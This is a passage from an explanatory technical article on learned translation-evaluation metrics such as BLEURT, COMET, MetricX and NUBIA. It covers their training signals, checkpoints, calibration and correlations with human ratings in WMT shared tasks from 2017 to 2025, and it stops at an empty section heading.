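Sellam and colleagues had 6.5 million pairs, too many to rate by hand, so they labelled them with existing programs. Suppose the original sentence is "The museum opened in 1932 near the old station" and mask filling replaces "opened" with "closed". The table lists the nine signals for this pair. The BLEU and ROUGE values are calculated from the two sentences, with ROUGE computed on unigrams. The likelihoods, the BERTScore and the entailment probabilities are invented.

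| Signal | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | N-gram precision | 0.66 |
| ROUGE | Precision, recall and F1 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 |
| BERTScore | Precision, recall and F1 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Four back-translation likelihoods | How probable one sentence is as a round-trip translation of the other | About −1.2 each |
| Entailment | Probabilities that the original implies the altered sentence, contradicts it, or does neither | 0.01, 0.97, 0.02 |
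| Back-translation flag | Whether back-translation produced the altered sentence | No |

The likelihoods need some explanation. For an original $z$ and an altered version $\tilde{z}$, the signal is the logarithm of the probability that a round trip through French turns $z$ into $\tilde{z}$, divided by the number of tokens in $\tilde{z}$:

$$\tau = \frac{\log P(\tilde{z} \mid z)}{|\tilde{z}|}, \qquad P(\tilde{z} \mid z) \approx P_{\text{fr} \to \text{en}}(\tilde{z} \mid z_{\text{fr}}^*)$$

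An exact calculation would add up the probabilities over every possible French sentence, but Sellam and colleagues used only the translation model's best French version, $z_{\text{fr}}^*$. In the example, the model might give each of the eight unchanged words a log probability of −0.2 and "closed" one of, say, −9, because the French sentence means that the museum opened. The total is −10.6, or about −1.2 per word. A faithful round trip would score about −0.2. Repeating the calculation in the opposite direction, and then in both directions through German, gives four likelihoods in total.

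Each signal has its own linear layer on top of the shared summary vector, and the warm-up minimises a weighted sum of the errors over all $M$ synthetic pairs:

$$\ell_{\text{warm-up}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{9} \gamma_k \, \ell_k(\tau_k^m, \hat{\tau}_k^m)$$

For numerical signals, $\ell_k$ is the squared error divided by the number of values, so ROUGE's three values don't count three times as much as BLEU's one. For entailment and the flag, $\ell_k$ is cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. The weights $\gamma_k$ come from a search for the combination that worked best on held-out WMT ratings. To keep the search small, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore shared one weight, the four likelihoods shared another, and entailment and the flag shared a third.

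### From the signals to a rating

The signals for the museum sentence conflict. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore are high because only one word has changed, but the entailment classifier labels the pair a contradiction. The network is trained to predict all of these signals from the same summary vector, so training favors a vector that encodes both the similar wording and the conflict in meaning.

Human ratings are used only in the last stage of training, and only for real translations, so no person ever rates the museum pair. For example, a WMT reference might read "The factory opened in May", while a system's output has "closed" instead of "opened". If the raters' standardised score is −1.2 and the network predicts 0.3, the squared error is 2.25, and training shifts the parameters toward lower scores for contradictions like this. After many such corrections, the finished metric might give the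 museum pair −0.9. It computes this score in a single pass through the network, without running BLEU, the translation models or the entailment classifier again.

### Which signals helped

Sellam and colleagues compared models trained with and without the warm-up. On the 2017 WMT data, the warm-up raised the average Kendall's tau between the metric and the raters from 0.598 to 0.625 for the 24-layer model and from 0.568 to 0.610 for a 12-layer model. The 12-layer model with the warm-up scored higher than the 24-layer model without it. The average gains on the 2018 and 2019 data were only 0.006 to 0.013, which they attribute to the larger number of ratings available for those years.

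They then warmed the model up on each type of signal alone, and on all types except one. BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation likelihoods each improved agreement with the raters, and removing any of them reduced it. Agreement fell when BLEU or ROUGE was used alone and rose when either was removed, so training a network to imitate a poor metric seems to make the network slightly worse at evaluating text.

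Sellam and colleagues kept BLEU and ROUGE anyway. They reasoned that removing them might help a little on the 2017 data but could hurt on future tasks where word overlap does agree with human judgment. That worry is reasonable, since the experiment covered only one year of news translation into English, but they did not test it. The shared weight may also have made BLEU and ROUGE look worse, because the search could not lower their weight without also lowering the weight of BERTScore, one of the most useful signals.

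In a follow-up study, the warm-up helped with single sentences but not clearly with ranking systems. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (Sellam, Pu and colleagues, 2020) compared BLEURT with similar models without the warm-up. On the 2019 data for translation into English, BLEURT's average segment-level agreement was 0.339, against 0.326 for a 24-layer model without the warm-up. At the system level, a 12-layer model without it had the highest average correlation of the three, 0.974 against BLEURT's 0.966.

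The same researchers also tried a warm-up in other languages. Their early experiments were inconclusive, so they fine-tuned multilingual models directly on the ratings for all languages.

### What the number means

A BLEURT score is a predicted rating, and its scale depends on the ratings and examples used to train the checkpoint, which is a released version of the model's parameters. The first six checkpoints, from 2020, predict WMT ratings standardised for each rater. If a rater's scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 15, a translation rated 85 gets 1.0 and one rated 40 gets −2.0. Zero therefore means a roughly average translation, so negative scores are normal. The original documentation, which survives in a copy of the project called *bleurt zh*, advises users to compare scores rather than interpret their absolute values.

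These checkpoints have no fixed maximum either. In an example from Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run metrics, "hello there" and "general kenobi" score 1.03 and 1.04 when each is compared with itself. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BLEURT* describes the output as always between 0 and approximately 1, but the original checkpoints can give scores below 0.

In 2021 Google replaced the earlier checkpoints with BLEURT-20 as the recommended one. According to Google Research, its scores fall roughly between 0 and 1, where 0 indicates random output and 1 perfect output, though some scores land outside that range. The scale is probably more consistent than before because of a new kind of synthetic training data. Besides about 430,000 sentence pairs with ratings from 2015 to 2019, BLEURT-20 was trained on about 160,000 artificial pairs, in which the candidate was either identical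 to the reference or made of random tokens. These pairs set the two ends of the scale but don't define the scores in between, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the translation is right.

A BLEURT score also mixes meaning and fluency. Most of the raters judged how well the output expressed the meaning of the reference, but their answers correlated strongly with fluency. Google Research says the synthetic noise blurs the distinction further.

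### BLEURT-20 and its smaller versions

Unlike the metric in the original paper, BLEURT-20 uses RemBERT, a 32-layer multilingual model with 579 million parameters. Google's page *BLEURT Checkpoints* describes the three-stage recipe only for the older, English-only versions. Google has tested BLEURT-20 on 13 languages: Chinese, Czech, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Tamil and Vietnamese. It should in theory work for the more than 100 languages in RemBERT's training data, but Google had no held-out ratings to check it against for most of them.

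A model of this size is slow. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021) describes the work behind BLEURT-20 and also presents smaller versions made by distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a large one's outputs. The agreement figures below are segment-level Kendall correlations on WMT's 2020 data, and the times are for 1,000 sentence pairs without a graphics card.

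| Version | Layers | Parameters | Agreement, into English | Agreement, from English | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 32 | 579 million | 0.228 | 0.520 | 80.4 |
| BLEURT-20-D12 | 12 | 167 million | 0.219 | 0.467 | 24.4 |
| BLEURT-20-D6 | 6 | 45 million | 0.211 | 0.429 | 5.4 |
| BLEURT-20-D3 | 3 | 30 million | 0.191 | 0.385 | 2.7 |

The six-layer version is 15 times as fast as the full model. It keeps 93% of the full model's agreement for translation into English but only 83% for translation from English, where the metric must handle many languages. On a graphics card the full model takes 3.8 minutes, and grouping sentences of similar length can make it two to ten times faster.

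Each checkpoint is a separate model, and scores from two of them are not comparable, even when one is a distilled copy of the other. A paper that reports "BLEURT" without naming the checkpoint therefore does not specify which model it used. Google's software defaults to a two-layer test model, which Google Research calls very inaccurate. On the 2019 data, the original documentation gives that model an average Kendall's tau of 0.283, below BERTScore's 0.300, while the 12-layer checkpoint reached 0.337. Hugging Face's code loads the 12-layer checkpoint by default, although its metric card names the two-layer one. *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026) gives exact checkpoints for COMET, xCOMET and MetricX in its list of metrics, but only a link to the official scripts for BLEURT.

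The checkpoint also sets the maximum input length. The limit is 128 or 512 tokens for the original checkpoints and 512 for BLEURT-20. It covers the reference, the candidate and three special tokens, and the program cuts off any excess. With a limit of 128, two texts of equal length can have up to about 62 tokens each, which is enough for most sentences but not for a paragraph.

### COMET and MetricX

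BLEURT compares a translation only with the reference. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also uses the source text, which helps when the reference is loose. If the human translator left out a detail that the candidate keeps, the detail looks like an error until it is compared with the source.

COMET passes the source, the candidate and the reference separately through XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. Where BERTScore's developers picked one layer, COMET combines the layers with weights that it sets during training. It then averages the token vectors to get one vector for each text: $\mathbf{s}$ for the source, $\mathbf{h}$ for the candidate and $\mathbf{r}$ for the reference. A small network predicts the human score from

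$$[\mathbf{h};\ \mathbf{r};\ \mathbf{h} \odot \mathbf{s};\ \mathbf{h} \odot \mathbf{r};\ |\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{s}|;\ |\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{r}|]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and the semicolons join the vectors end to end. The products and differences show directly where the candidate departs from the other two texts. Rei and colleagues left out $\mathbf{s}$ itself because adding it hardly changed the results, but the terms that compare it with the candidate did improve agreement with raters. They trained this design on squared error, as BLEURT's developers had, and also built a variant that learns from pairs of better and worse translations. For WMT 2020, *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) reports a move to the large version of XLM-RoBERTa. A later member of the family, xCOMET, also marks the erroneous stretches of text.

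MetricX is a regression model from Google. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) built the 2025 version on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as BLEURT-20. They fine-tuned it first on direct assessment scores, then on a mixture of direct assessment and MQM scores. Like BLEURT's developers, they added synthetic examples of faults that are rare in the WMT data, including omissions, missing punctuation and fluent translations of a different sentence. MetricX normally predicts an MQM penalty, so lower scores are better, unlike with BLEURT and COMET. Earlier versions kept the penalty between 0 and 25, but MetricX-25 can predict higher penalties for long passages.

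With the source text, these metrics can also work without a reference. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) used both xCOMET and MetricX-24 with only the source and the candidate. The reference adds little for MetricX-25. On WMT's 2024 English–German data, Juraska and colleagues measured a segment-level pairwise accuracy of 55.5% with the reference and 54.8% without it. On English–Spanish, the version without it scored slightly higher.

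## How NUBIA works

NUBIA, the "NeUral Based Interchangeability Assessor" (Kane, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2020), estimates how interchangeable a candidate and a reference are on a scale from 0 to 1. For every pair, it computes a few signals, such as similarity and entailment, keeps them as separate numbers and combines them with a very small model. BLEURT uses such signals only during training.

NUBIA has three modules. A feature extractor converts the two sentences into six or eight numbers, an aggregator combines them into a raw score, and a calibrator puts that score on the 0-to-1 scale.

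### The features

One feature is semantic similarity, which comes from a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on STS-B, a set of 8,628 sentence pairs rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Like BLEURT, the model takes both sentences as one input and predicts the rating directly.

A separate RoBERTa-large model, fine-tuned on MNLI, supplies the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality as three more features. BLEURT's warm-up also uses these three probabilities. The neutral class covers unrelated sentences and candidates that add information.

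NUBIA tests whether the reference entails the candidate, so its entailment score is poor at detecting omissions. For example, "The museum opened in 1932 near the old station" implies "The museum opened in 1932", so a candidate that leaves out the location can still get a high entailment probability. NUBIA has to detect the omission through other features, mainly similarity.

The last two features are the perplexities of the reference and the candidate under GPT-2, a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. For a sentence of $n$ tokens,

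$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that GPT-2 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Garbled sentences are hard to predict, so their perplexity is high. The released code uses the logarithm of perplexity.

Perplexity measures predictability, which is not the same as quality. *Mind the Labels* (2022) used NUBIA to evaluate models that turn database facts into sentences. The output of a model trained on only 25 examples had a perplexity score of 5.34, better than the 5.88 for human-written sentences, although its BLEU was the lowest of all the trained models. Kane and colleagues suggest adding a feature from a model trained to recognise acceptable sentences.

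An optional setting includes each sentence's word count, which brings the total to eight features. The released code uses all eight by default.

### The aggregator

The aggregator is the only part of NUBIA that learns from ratings of translations. Kane and colleagues tried a linear regression, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and a small neural network. They describe the network as having ten hidden "layers", but they also call the inputs layers, so they probably mean ten units in one layer. Its raw score is then

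$$a = c + \sum_{k=1}^{10} u_k \tanh\left(b_k + \sum_j w_{kj} f_j\right)$$

where $f_j$ are the features and the other letters are parameters set in training. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It lets the network represent effects that a weighted sum cannot, for example that fluency matters less when the candidate contradicts the reference.

With eight inputs, this network has 101 parameters, compared with hundreds of millions in BLEURT, so it needs little data. Kane and colleagues trained it on 5,360 rated pairs for their 2017 test and 9,280 for the 2018 and 2019 tests. Adding the 2018 ratings did not improve performance. The feature extractors depend on much larger collections of text and labelled pairs, which other researchers had already assembled.

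### Calibration and a worked example

The aggregator's raw scores have no fixed limits, and a sentence compared with itself doesn't always get 1. The calibrator therefore divides the candidate's raw score by the score the candidate gets against itself, then clips the result:

$$\mathrm{NUBIA}(x, \hat{x}) = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{a(x, \hat{x})}{a(\hat{x}, \hat{x})}\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the reference and $\hat{x}$ is the candidate. The table shows the linear version with six features applied to two candidates for the reference "The museum opened in 1932 near the old station". One candidate is a paraphrase, "In 1932 the museum opened close to the old station", and the other replaces "opened" with "closed". All the numbers are invented, including the weights.

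| Feature | Weight | Paraphrase | "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.40 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Contradiction | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Neutral | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Entailment | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Log perplexity of reference | 0.05 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Log perplexity of candidate | −0.05 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Constant | | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| **Raw score** | | **0.78** | **−0.59** |

A sentence compared with itself should have a similarity of 5 and an entailment probability of 1. The two perplexity terms cancel, so its raw score is 2.0 + 0.2 − 1.3, or 0.90. The paraphrase gets 0.78/0.90, or 0.86. The contradiction gets −0.66, which the calibrator raises to 0.

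The released code calibrates differently. It compares the reference with itself, as WL Research's *What is NUBIA?*, an explainer from the group behind the metric, also describes, and it doesn't simply divide:

$$1 - \frac{a(x, x) - a(x, \hat{x})}{|a(x, x)| + 1}$$

The code then clips the result to the same range. In the example, the paraphrase now gets 0.94 and the contradiction 0.21. When the reference's own score is positive, only raw scores of −1 or less become 0. The code can therefore still rank many poor candidates that the published formula would give the same score.

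Both versions cap the final score at 1, which can hide differences between high-scoring candidates. Suppose two candidates have raw scores of 0.93 and 1.05, while a sentence compared with itself gets 0.90. Both candidates then get a final score of exactly 1. This could happen when the reference is clumsy and the candidates are more fluent. If two strong systems often reach the limit, their average scores also move closer together. These effects follow from the definition and are not experimental findings.

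### What each feature contributes

Kane and colleagues trained the neural aggregator on different subsets of the features and tested each version on the 2017 WMT data, which has 3,920 translations into English, each rated by at least 15 people. The table gives Pearson's *r* between the aggregator's scores and the human ratings, averaged over seven source languages.

| Features | Average *r* |
|---|---|
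| Perplexity | 0.478 |
| Inference | 0.623 |
| Inference and perplexity | 0.673 |
| Similarity | 0.723 |
| Similarity and inference | 0.738 |
| Similarity and perplexity | 0.764 |
| All | 0.777 |

"Inference" means the three probabilities from the MNLI model. "Perplexity" seems to include the sentence lengths, because the last row exactly matches the eight-feature version's result. Without the lengths, the full metric reached 0.770.

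Similarity is the most useful feature by itself. Perplexity is the weakest, but adding it to similarity gives a gain of 0.041, compared with 0.015 for inference. Inference probably adds less because a candidate that contradicts the reference usually has low similarity too, whereas perplexity measures fluency, which neither RoBERTa model was trained to judge.

Perplexity alone also comes close to BLEU, which averages 0.484 on the same data, even though GPT-2 never compares the candidate with the reference. Raters evidently marked down many translations because they were hard to read. Fluency may be less informative for newer systems, which rarely produce garbled sentences.

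### Which sentences the metrics misjudge

A correlation doesn't show where a metric goes wrong, so Kane and colleagues also plotted BLEU, ROUGE-L and NUBIA against the human ratings for the whole 2017 set. BLEU rarely gave a high score to a translation that people rated badly, but its scores for highly rated translations covered almost the whole range and were perhaps more often low than high. BLEU was therefore better at identifying bad translations than good ones, a weakness that matters more as translation systems improve. ROUGE-L was more balanced, but it scored some bad translations too high and some good ones too low.

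NUBIA's scores followed the ratings more closely over the whole range. Its visible fault was the opposite of BLEU's, as it scored some bad translations too high. In the first version of the paper, Kane and colleagues wrote that this was unlikely to cause large errors or leave much room for exploitation. They had not tested this claim and removed it from the peer-reviewed version. Both versions list deliberate attacks on the metric as an open question.

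### Is NUBIA explainable?

The first version of the NUBIA paper, from April 2020, described the metric as "explainable", and WL Research's launch announcement, *Introducing NUBIA* (2020), described it as "interpretable". The peer-reviewed version, from December, omits this claim. The argument for calling NUBIA interpretable is that users can see the separate features as well as the final score.

An example in WL Research's code repository, *NUBIA*, compares the reference "The dinner was delicious" with the candidate "The dinner did not taste good". The final score is 0.19, with a similarity of 1.46 out of 5 and a 99.9% probability of contradiction. A user can see that the candidate's meaning is wrong, not just its wording. In another of the group's examples, "He agreed to a proposal of mine" and "He gave his agreement to my proposal" get a BLEU score of only 0.28 but a NUBIA score of 0.95,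 with a similarity of 4.67 and a 99.2% probability of entailment.

The features can also distinguish systems that have the same final score. In *Mind the Labels*, a model trained on 25 examples and a model that had to guess how two things were related both scored 0.65. The guessing model had a higher average contradiction probability, at 14.9% against 8.4%. The model trained on 25 examples had more neutral output, at 27.3% against 18.5%, which suggests that it more often added or changed information without contradicting the reference outright.

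Vejvar and Fujimoto (2023) found an even clearer case with ASPIRO, a method for turning database facts into sentences with a large language model. All four of their main set-ups had a final NUBIA score of 0.87, so the score did not reflect a fall in the average probability of contradiction from 4.88% to 1.54%. They attribute much of the drop to fewer sentences that reversed a relation, such as one in which a character created its designer.

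NUBIA's features don't show how the aggregator arrived at its score. *Mind the Labels* includes a baseline that only prints the parts of each database fact side by side. The baseline's output had the highest similarity of any system, 4.79, and the lowest contradiction, 1.2%, yet its NUBIA score was 0.74, compared with 0.88 for the best model. The text was much less predictable to GPT-2 and shorter than the references. Either feature could have lowered the score, but NUBIA's output doesn't show how much each one mattered.

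A linear aggregator would make it easier to work out how much each feature contributes to the score, because each contribution is the feature's value times a fixed weight. The linear version with eight features was also nearly as accurate on the 2017 data, with an average correlation of 0.767, 0.010 below the neural network's. However, the released code loads only neural aggregators.

The features can also be wrong. *Mind the Labels* also tested a model that never saw the relation between two things, in training or testing. Annotators found errors of meaning in 78 of 100 of its sentences, such as one stating that an athlete was born in Morocco when she had in fact competed for it. Yet on the full test set, NUBIA gave this model an average entailment probability of 57%. The inference model seems to have accepted many false statements, and a user who relied on that feature would have thought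 the system far more accurate than it was. NUBIA's features therefore help diagnose a score, but they do not explain it fully or dependably.

### Limits

NUBIA works only in English because its feature extractors handle only English. All its human ratings came from translation. Kane and colleagues did not test it on summaries because they knew of no suitable set of rated examples. The code accepts one reference per candidate and truncates the input to its two RoBERTa models at 512 tokens, counting both sentences together.

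NUBIA is also slow because every score requires two large RoBERTa models and GPT-2, and the calibrator then runs the RoBERTa models again to compare a sentence with itself. Extracting the features took Kane and colleagues three hours on one graphics card for the 3,920 pairs from 2017, and four days for the roughly 490,000 pairs from 2018 and 2019. They suggested using lighter models or sharing layers to make it faster.

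### Uptake

NUBIA has had few users, mostly researchers who generate text from structured data. *Mind the Labels* and *ASPIRO* both belong to that field, where a separate contradiction figure is valuable because a fluent sentence can easily state a fact backwards. *BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) compared NUBIA with other metrics on 11 data sets. NUBIA did well on descriptions of structured data and badly on summaries.

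Few people seem to have used NUBIA beyond that, despite its strong result on image captions in the original paper. A snapshot of *nubia-score*, the Python package's statistics page on Ecosyste.ms, shows 68 downloads in a month, 51 GitHub stars and one dependent project. BERTScore and BLEURT cover more languages, and BERTScore is much faster.

Kane and colleagues expected NUBIA to improve as researchers replaced its parts with better language models. According to the same snapshot, however, the first and latest releases were both about three years old, and the available code still uses RoBERTa and GPT-2. Repro's *Kane et al. (2020)*, a page on a repackaged version of the software, reports that this version reproduced the features from one of the original examples but gave a different overall score. Researchers who report a NUBIA score should therefore also give the software version, the aggregator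 and the separate features.

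## Agreement with human ratings in machine translation

The BLEURT and NUBIA papers both used WMT's translations into English from 2017 to 2019, so their results allow a rough comparison of all three metrics. The table shows Pearson's *r* between each metric's scores and the human ratings of single translations from 2017, averaged over seven source languages.

| Metric | Average *r*, 2017 | Paper |
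|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.48 | Sellam and colleagues; Kane and colleagues |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | Sellam and colleagues |
| NUBIA | 0.78 | Kane and colleagues |
| BLEURT | 0.82 | Sellam and colleagues |

The square of *r* is the share of the variation in the ratings explained by a linear fit on the metric's scores. It is about 23% for BLEU, 59% for BERTScore and 67% for BLEURT. On these data, all three neural metrics were much better guides to sentence quality than BLEU.

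The three learned metrics differed little on the data from the next two years. WMT's official segment-level measure for 2018 and 2019 was a version of Kendall's tau that counts a pair of translations of the same sentence only if their ratings differ by at least 25 points out of 100. A tau of 0.34 means that the metric ordered 67% of the counted pairs as the raters did. Sellam and colleagues report 0.38 for BLEURT and 0.37 for BERTScore on the 2018 data, and 0.34 for both on the 2019 data. NUBIA was close to them in 2018 and fell below both in 2019. BLEU was still much lower, at 0.23 in 2018 and 0.22 in 2019.

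BLEURT still led BERTScore on the 2019 data by ordinary Kendall's tau, 0.34 to 0.32. But this measure also compares translations of different sentences, so a metric can score higher by detecting which sentences are hard to translate. That doesn't help anyone choose between two translations of the same sentence.

### Noisier ratings and other obstacles

The ratings themselves changed after 2017. Each translation in the 2017 set had ratings from at least 15 people, while those from 2018 and 2019 often had only one or two. If a metric's correlation with the true quality is $r_{\text{true}}$, its expected correlation with an average of $k$ ratings is

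$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of true quality across translations and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the error in a single rating. Suppose that the two variances are equal. Two metrics with true correlations of 0.80 and 0.85 would then get 0.77 and 0.82 against the average of 15 ratings, but 0.57 and 0.60 against a single rating.

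Noise therefore lowers every metric's result and narrows the gaps between metrics. In this example it removes only about a quarter of the gap, so it probably doesn't fully explain why BLEURT's lead disappeared. The official measure also changed, and the translation systems had improved, which leaves smaller differences for a metric to detect.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the same metric name can refer to different versions. The 0.77 for BERTScore in 2017 was computed with RoBERTa-large. With ordinary BERT, Chen and colleagues got an average of 0.718 on that year's data. The choice of language model therefore makes about as much difference as the choice between BERTScore and BLEURT. NUBIA's lead of 0.01 over BERTScore in 2017 is too small to mean much when the two numbers come from different papers.

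System-level results from these years are even less dependable, because some language pairs had very few systems. In the BERTScore paper, Zhang and colleagues report correlations from 0.05 to 0.96, depending on the metric, for the five systems that translated Turkish into English in 2018. With so few systems, misjudging one can greatly lower a metric's correlation. If the systems were random draws from a normally distributed population in which a metric's true correlation was 0.8, the middle 95% of correlations from samples of five would range from roughly −0.28 to 0.99.

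Zhang and colleagues tried to get around this shortage by creating hybrid systems. For each sentence, a hybrid uses the translation from a randomly chosen real system. This method can produce as many systems as anyone wants, but it adds no new translations, so it can't make up for having only five real systems to learn from.

### Expert ratings and the case against BLEU

COMET and a multilingual version of BLEURT joined the WMT comparison in 2020. From 2021 the organisers of the metrics task collected MQM ratings, for which experts counted translation errors. The organisers considered these more reliable than their earlier ratings. This was a harder test for the fine-tuned metrics because they had been trained mostly on direct assessment scores.

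In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) advised researchers to give up BLEU for neural metrics. They ranked metrics by their agreement with human ratings in many separate comparisons and averaged the ranks, so a lower figure is better. BLEURT-20 had an average rank of 1.91 and BERTScore 3.88, ahead of the n-gram metrics chrF at 4.70 and BLEU at 5.31.

This is the best direct evidence that BLEURT is more accurate than BERTScore. The organisers ran both metrics on the same translations and compared their scores with the same expert ratings, and neither metric's developers had chosen the test. The metrics also ranked as their designs would suggest, with the fine-tuned one first, the embedding-based one second and the two n-gram metrics last.

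Fine-tuned metrics did well again in 2023 and 2024, even on translations by large language models. But expert ratings are expensive, so the tests in these years covered few language pairs. The three pairs in the 2024 test were English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. All these languages have plenty of text for training a language model, and the translations were mostly single sentences.

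### The reversal of 2025

WMT changed its test substantially in 2025. It covered 16 language pairs, including English–Bhojpuri and English–Maasai, with around 20 translation systems for each. The segments were paragraphs, and the organisers used a program to select source texts that would be hard to translate. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics and judges on these data. The table gives average results for the 14 language pairs with references, measured by tie-adjusted pairwise accuracy for segments and soft pairwise accuracy for systems.

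| Metric | Type | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Embedding-based | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | N-gram | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | Embedding-based | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| BLEU | N-gram | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Fine-tuned | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Fine-tuned | 0.539 | 0.727 |
| sentinel-cand | Fine-tuned, candidate only | 0.494 | 0.572 |
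| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.352 | 0.833 |

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to give a rating. TASER-Ref, for example, uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and includes the reference in the prompt. Such judges took the top places at the system level. The other metrics ranked very differently from before. BLEU, which the organisers had advised everyone to abandon three years earlier, beat COMET-22 at both levels and tied with BERTScore at the system level.

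Nobody entered BLEURT or NUBIA, so the 2025 results don't show directly how either would have done. COMET-22 is the nearest substitute for BLEURT, because it is also a pretrained network fine-tuned on direct assessment scores from WMT. The age of COMET-22's training data doesn't seem to be the main problem, because MetricX-25, a much larger network with training data up to 2023, got the same segment-level score when it used the reference.

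YiSi-1's formula is very similar to BERTScore's, and both metrics used XLM-RoBERTa for most languages. YiSi-1 differs mainly in its idf weights and greater emphasis on recall, and it used a separate BERT model for Chinese. Its lead of 0.021 at the system level suggests that these settings can matter, although WMT ran BERTScore only with F1 and without idf.

### How large the segment-level differences are

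Another baseline, sentinel-src, helps to interpret the segment-level scores. It predicts quality from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and earns credit only for pairs that the raters also scored equally. Its score was 0.193, which implies that the raters tied about 19% of the pairs. A metric that guessed the order of every pair at random would order half of the other 81% correctly and score about 0.40.

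BERTScore was therefore 0.15 above random guessing and COMET-22 was 0.14 above it, a difference of 14 pairs in every thousand. The statistical test placed YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore in separate groups, first, second and third, but a lead of 0.001 has no practical value even if it is statistically significant. Remarkably, the fine-tuned metrics had no lead over simple counts of shared characters.

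Claude 4 scored below random guessing, although it ranked whole systems very well. A likely cause is that LLM judges tend to give round numbers, so they often score two translations equally when the raters did not. The procedure that adjusts for ties can turn small score differences into ties, but it can't break existing ties. Averaging over many passages removes this problem, because two systems almost never have identical averages.

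Low segment-level agreement also reflects how much people disagree. In *Hy-MT3*, a report on its translation models, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) had ten professional annotators score three translations of each of 217 Chinese or English texts. English translation experts then revised the scores, and the team treated the average of the revised scores as correct. On average, the annotators ordered only 54.7% of the pairs correctly, and the best annotator reached 61.3%. The test favored the annotators, since their own scores contributed to the average. The percentages aren't directly comparable with WMT's, but they make a metric's 55% look less poor.

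### What might explain the reversal

Lavie and colleagues called the result surprising and checked several possible explanations. They first tried ordinary pairwise accuracy at the system level, which gave almost the same scores and order as the soft version. This also rules out a concern about BLEU and chrF, which normally pool counts over the whole test set. The soft version averages their segment scores instead, but the ordinary version doesn't need to. However, the researchers did not try a different measure at the segment level, where the result was most surprising.

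The organisers' second suspicion, which proved more useful, was that a metric may overrate translation systems tuned to score well on it. Some teams tune their systems this way, for example by using the metric as the reward in training. The organisers repeated the system-level comparison with only those systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

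| Metric | All systems | Selected systems |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

After the tuned systems were removed, COMET-22 caught up with BLEU and BERTScore, whose results barely changed. Tuned systems thus seem to account for most of COMET-22's deficit at the system level. They don't explain why fine-tuned metrics lost the clear lead they had in 2022, because COMET-22 did not pull ahead of BLEU. The analysis did not cover single segments.

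Sentinel-cand, which scores the candidate without comparing it with the source or the reference, shows the biggest gain in the table. It is unlikely that many teams tuned their systems on such an obscure metric. But sentinel-cand uses the same type of network as COMET-22 and was also trained on WMT ratings, so the two may give high scores to some of the same kinds of translation. If so, tuning a system on COMET will also raise its scores under other fine-tuned metrics.

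The organisers also examined the quality of the references, which raters in the human evaluation scored alongside the machine translations without assuming the references were correct. The reference alone ranked first for five language pairs, including English–Estonian and English–Icelandic. It ranked near the middle for English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, sharing ranks 11 to 13 out of 19 in English–Chinese.

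BERTScore's average system-level agreement was 0.148 lower on language pairs with poor references. The drop was similar for YiSi-1 (0.163), chrF (0.152) and BLEU (0.151), but only 0.043 for COMET-22, which also uses the source text. Several LLM judges that used no references did better on the pairs with poor references, in some cases by almost 0.2.

Poor references lowered the results of both BERTScore and BLEU, so they can't explain why the two metrics did so well. The good results depended on good references, and anyone using BERTScore with hastily made ones should expect considerably less than the average of 0.770. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the comparison also involves different languages. The three target languages in the group with poor references are all widely used, and language models handle them well, which may explain part of the judges' improvement there.

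None of these checks explains the segment-level result. The organisers mention other changes they did not test separately, including harder source texts, paragraph-length segments, fewer segments and a wider range of languages. Long segments are a plausible cause, because COMET-22 was trained on ratings of single sentences. A wider range of languages could also hurt a fine-tuned metric, since most of its training ratings come from a few language pairs, while chrF needs no training.

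### Accuracy or fluency

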